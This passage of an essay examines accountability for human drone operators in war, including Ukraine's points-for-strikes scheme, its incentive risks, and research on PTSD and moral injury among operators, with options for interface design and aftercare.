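The experiments also counted mistakes, but some of the worst conduct in war is deliberate. An operator can correctly identify a wounded man and kill him anyway. The effect of accountability then depends on whom the operator has to answer to. Wilkins cites an experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their opinions to someone who disagreed either thought in more complex ways or shifted their opinions. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people don't know what their audience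 wants to hear, but soldiers usually know what their commander wants.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine uses a points scheme called Army of Drones: Bonus to show its drone units which results it values most. Under the scheme, which expanded in 2025, a unit uploads video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit receives points that depend on the target. It can spend them on drones and other equipment in a state-run online market. In 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, and the reward for killing a soldier rose from six points to twelve. Capturing a soldier alive earned more than killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

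Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted the scheme as minister for digital transformation, argued that it sends equipment to the units that use it best and gives the government better information about the fighting. The government can also change the value of a target when its priorities change. These are serious advantages for a country short of weapons, and crews who had waited months for drones through ordinary channels had good reason to welcome the scheme. Critics object to assigning a value to a death. Some soldiers have also complained that units argue over who hit a target, or attack disabled vehicles to collect points.

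The scheme improves traceability in one respect, because each confirmed strike leaves a video, a time and the name of a unit, which is more than investigators have for most deaths in war. But a unit has little reason to upload a strike that hit the wrong house, and it earns nothing when a crew sees a child and holds its fire. The archive will therefore mostly contain strikes that units are proud of. It also links each strike only to a unit, but an inquiry would need to know who identified the target.

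A game-like points table is unlikely to make a crew defending its own country, perhaps its own town, forget that the war is real, as Sparrow feared console-style controls might. The more practical danger is that points reward the number of strikes. In the flight simulator, students who had to answer for speed did not become more accurate, and a crew that needs twelve more points for a new drone has a reason not to check whether a man is trying to surrender. The larger reward for prisoners reduces this incentive only when capture is feasible.

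Counts of confirmed strikes cannot show whether the scheme has made crews more or less careful. If units attack a type of target more often after its point value rises, that shows points influence them, but not that they choose lawful targets more reliably. Ukraine could find out by reviewing all the video from a random sample of missions before and after a change in point values, including missions that earned no points. Reviewers would count the strikes on people who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the times a crew held back. The scheme could also award points for holding back.

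### What crews see and what it does to them

Feeling responsible may cause operators distress. Sparrow distinguishes the stress of witnessing terrible events from the stress of taking part in them. An operator may watch at close quarters, unable to help, as soldiers on her own side die or civilians are massacred. If her system lets her intervene, she may also come to regret what she did or failed to do, and Sparrow expects this regret to be the most intense source of stress. Giving her more power is no easy solution, because she would then have more to regret. He thinks the worst regret is over something she could never have changed.

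Operators who work far from the war also find it harder than soldiers in the field to prepare themselves for combat and to talk about it afterwards with people who were there. A Predator pilot in Nevada may take part in a strike and be home with his family that evening. Sparrow cites reports from the 2000s of exhausted crews and strained families, although he thinks working remotely may still be better for operators than going to the front.

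His advice to designers therefore conflicts with itself. The vivid sensors he recommends may add to operators' distress, since he expects abstract displays to cause little or no trauma and more immersive ones to increase stress. He asks designers to consider both the benefits of vivid sensors and this distress, but doesn't say which matters more.

Surveys suggest that most crews do not develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. They compared this with 10% to 18% among military personnel returning from deployment. The rate in drone operators' medical records was under 1%, so many of those with symptoms had probably not sought help. Pilots may fear losing permission to fly if they report symptoms.

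Pilots of crewed aircraft are a closer comparison because they have similar training and also attack from a distance. In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and number of deployments. The records would have missed anyone who did not report a problem, but presumably in both groups.

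Much of the strain seems to have little to do with killing. In an Air Force survey made public in 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, as did 48% of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. Crews mainly blamed long hours and constantly changing shifts, caused by staff shortages.

PTSD may also be the wrong measure of harm to operators, because it is usually associated with fear for one's own life, and an operator in Nevada is in no danger. Researchers use the term *moral injury* for the lasting harm that can follow when people do, fail to prevent, witness or learn about something that violates their deeply held moral beliefs. Brett Litz and colleagues set out this account in 2009, emphasising guilt and shame more than fear. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who had used the term earlier for Vietnam veterans, emphasised betrayal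 by someone in authority.

Killing seems to harm soldiers beyond the other effects of combat. Shira Maguen and colleagues studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, about 40% of whom reported killing or being responsible for a killing. Those soldiers had more symptoms of PTSD, more alcohol abuse and more trouble with anger and relationships than the others, even after the researchers accounted for how much combat they had seen. These were soldiers on the ground, so the study doesn't show how much harm killing through a screen does.

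The American surveys are also a poor guide to Ukraine. Many Ukrainian operators fly small explosive drones from a cellar or trench a few kilometres from the front, while Russian forces try to find and kill them. The operators see the last seconds of a person's life through the drone's camera, often several times a day. Their distress could combine fear with guilt in a way that a survey of crews in Nevada would not detect.

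### Should designers spare operators the distress?

One answer to Sparrow's conflict is to accept the distress as fitting. Someone who kills a child by mistake and feels no distress seems to have missed something, even if he was as blameless as Kiener's careful lorry driver. An army that tried to remove this feeling entirely would train people to care less about whom they kill.

Some of this distress is justified, but most of it is not. A person can have good reason to grieve but not to drink every night for ten years. The pilot who lay awake over the labourer felt guilty about the one thing he could not have changed, so his guilt was mistaken as well as painful. Working six night shifts in a row does not make anyone more conscientious, and hiring more crews would reduce that strain without making anyone feel less responsible for a strike.

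The army could instead soften the interface, for example by replacing faces with icons or ending the video at impact. This is dangerous before a strike. In Kabul, a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, and a display that hid such details would have removed the crew's chance of noticing. Softening is easier to justify after a strike. Someone has to look at the damage to learn who was hit, but that can be someone other than the operator who fired. The operator can then learn the result without watching a man bleed to death for twenty minutes.

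However, softening the picture may only postpone the harm. According to Litz, learning about a wrong can alone cause moral injury. An operator who discovers a year later that the icon she approved represented a family may suffer as much as if she had seen them, and may also feel that her own army deceived her.

The remaining answer is to keep the interface vivid where the decision depends on it and to support operators afterwards. This seems the best of the three, but its value depends on the kind of support. Many organisations offer a single session of counselling soon after a traumatic event because it is cheap and easy to schedule, but a 2002 Cochrane review of trials found that it did not prevent PTSD. The US Air Force has placed psychologists and chaplains with security clearances in drone units, so that crews can talk about missions they may not discuss at home. This gives crews some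 of the conversation that Sparrow thought remote operators lacked, but they will use it only if what they say stays out of the investigation.

Operators also need to know what happened. After the strike on the truck outside the farmhouse, the army could go through the log with the operator. She could then stop wondering whether reacting faster would have saved the boy, though this would not bring her peace. She might still ask whether she should have waited before approving the attack, which is a question she does have to answer.

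Sometimes the log will show that the operator could have prevented the death. Sparrow's standard requires her to know precisely what she is responsible for, so she has to be told, even though a psychologist might prefer to keep this from her, at least for a while, and a commander might prefer never to mention it. The army can choose a good moment to tell her and make sure that she does not hear it alone. It should also tell her who else was responsible, since she probably had too many drones to watch, and someone else decided how many.
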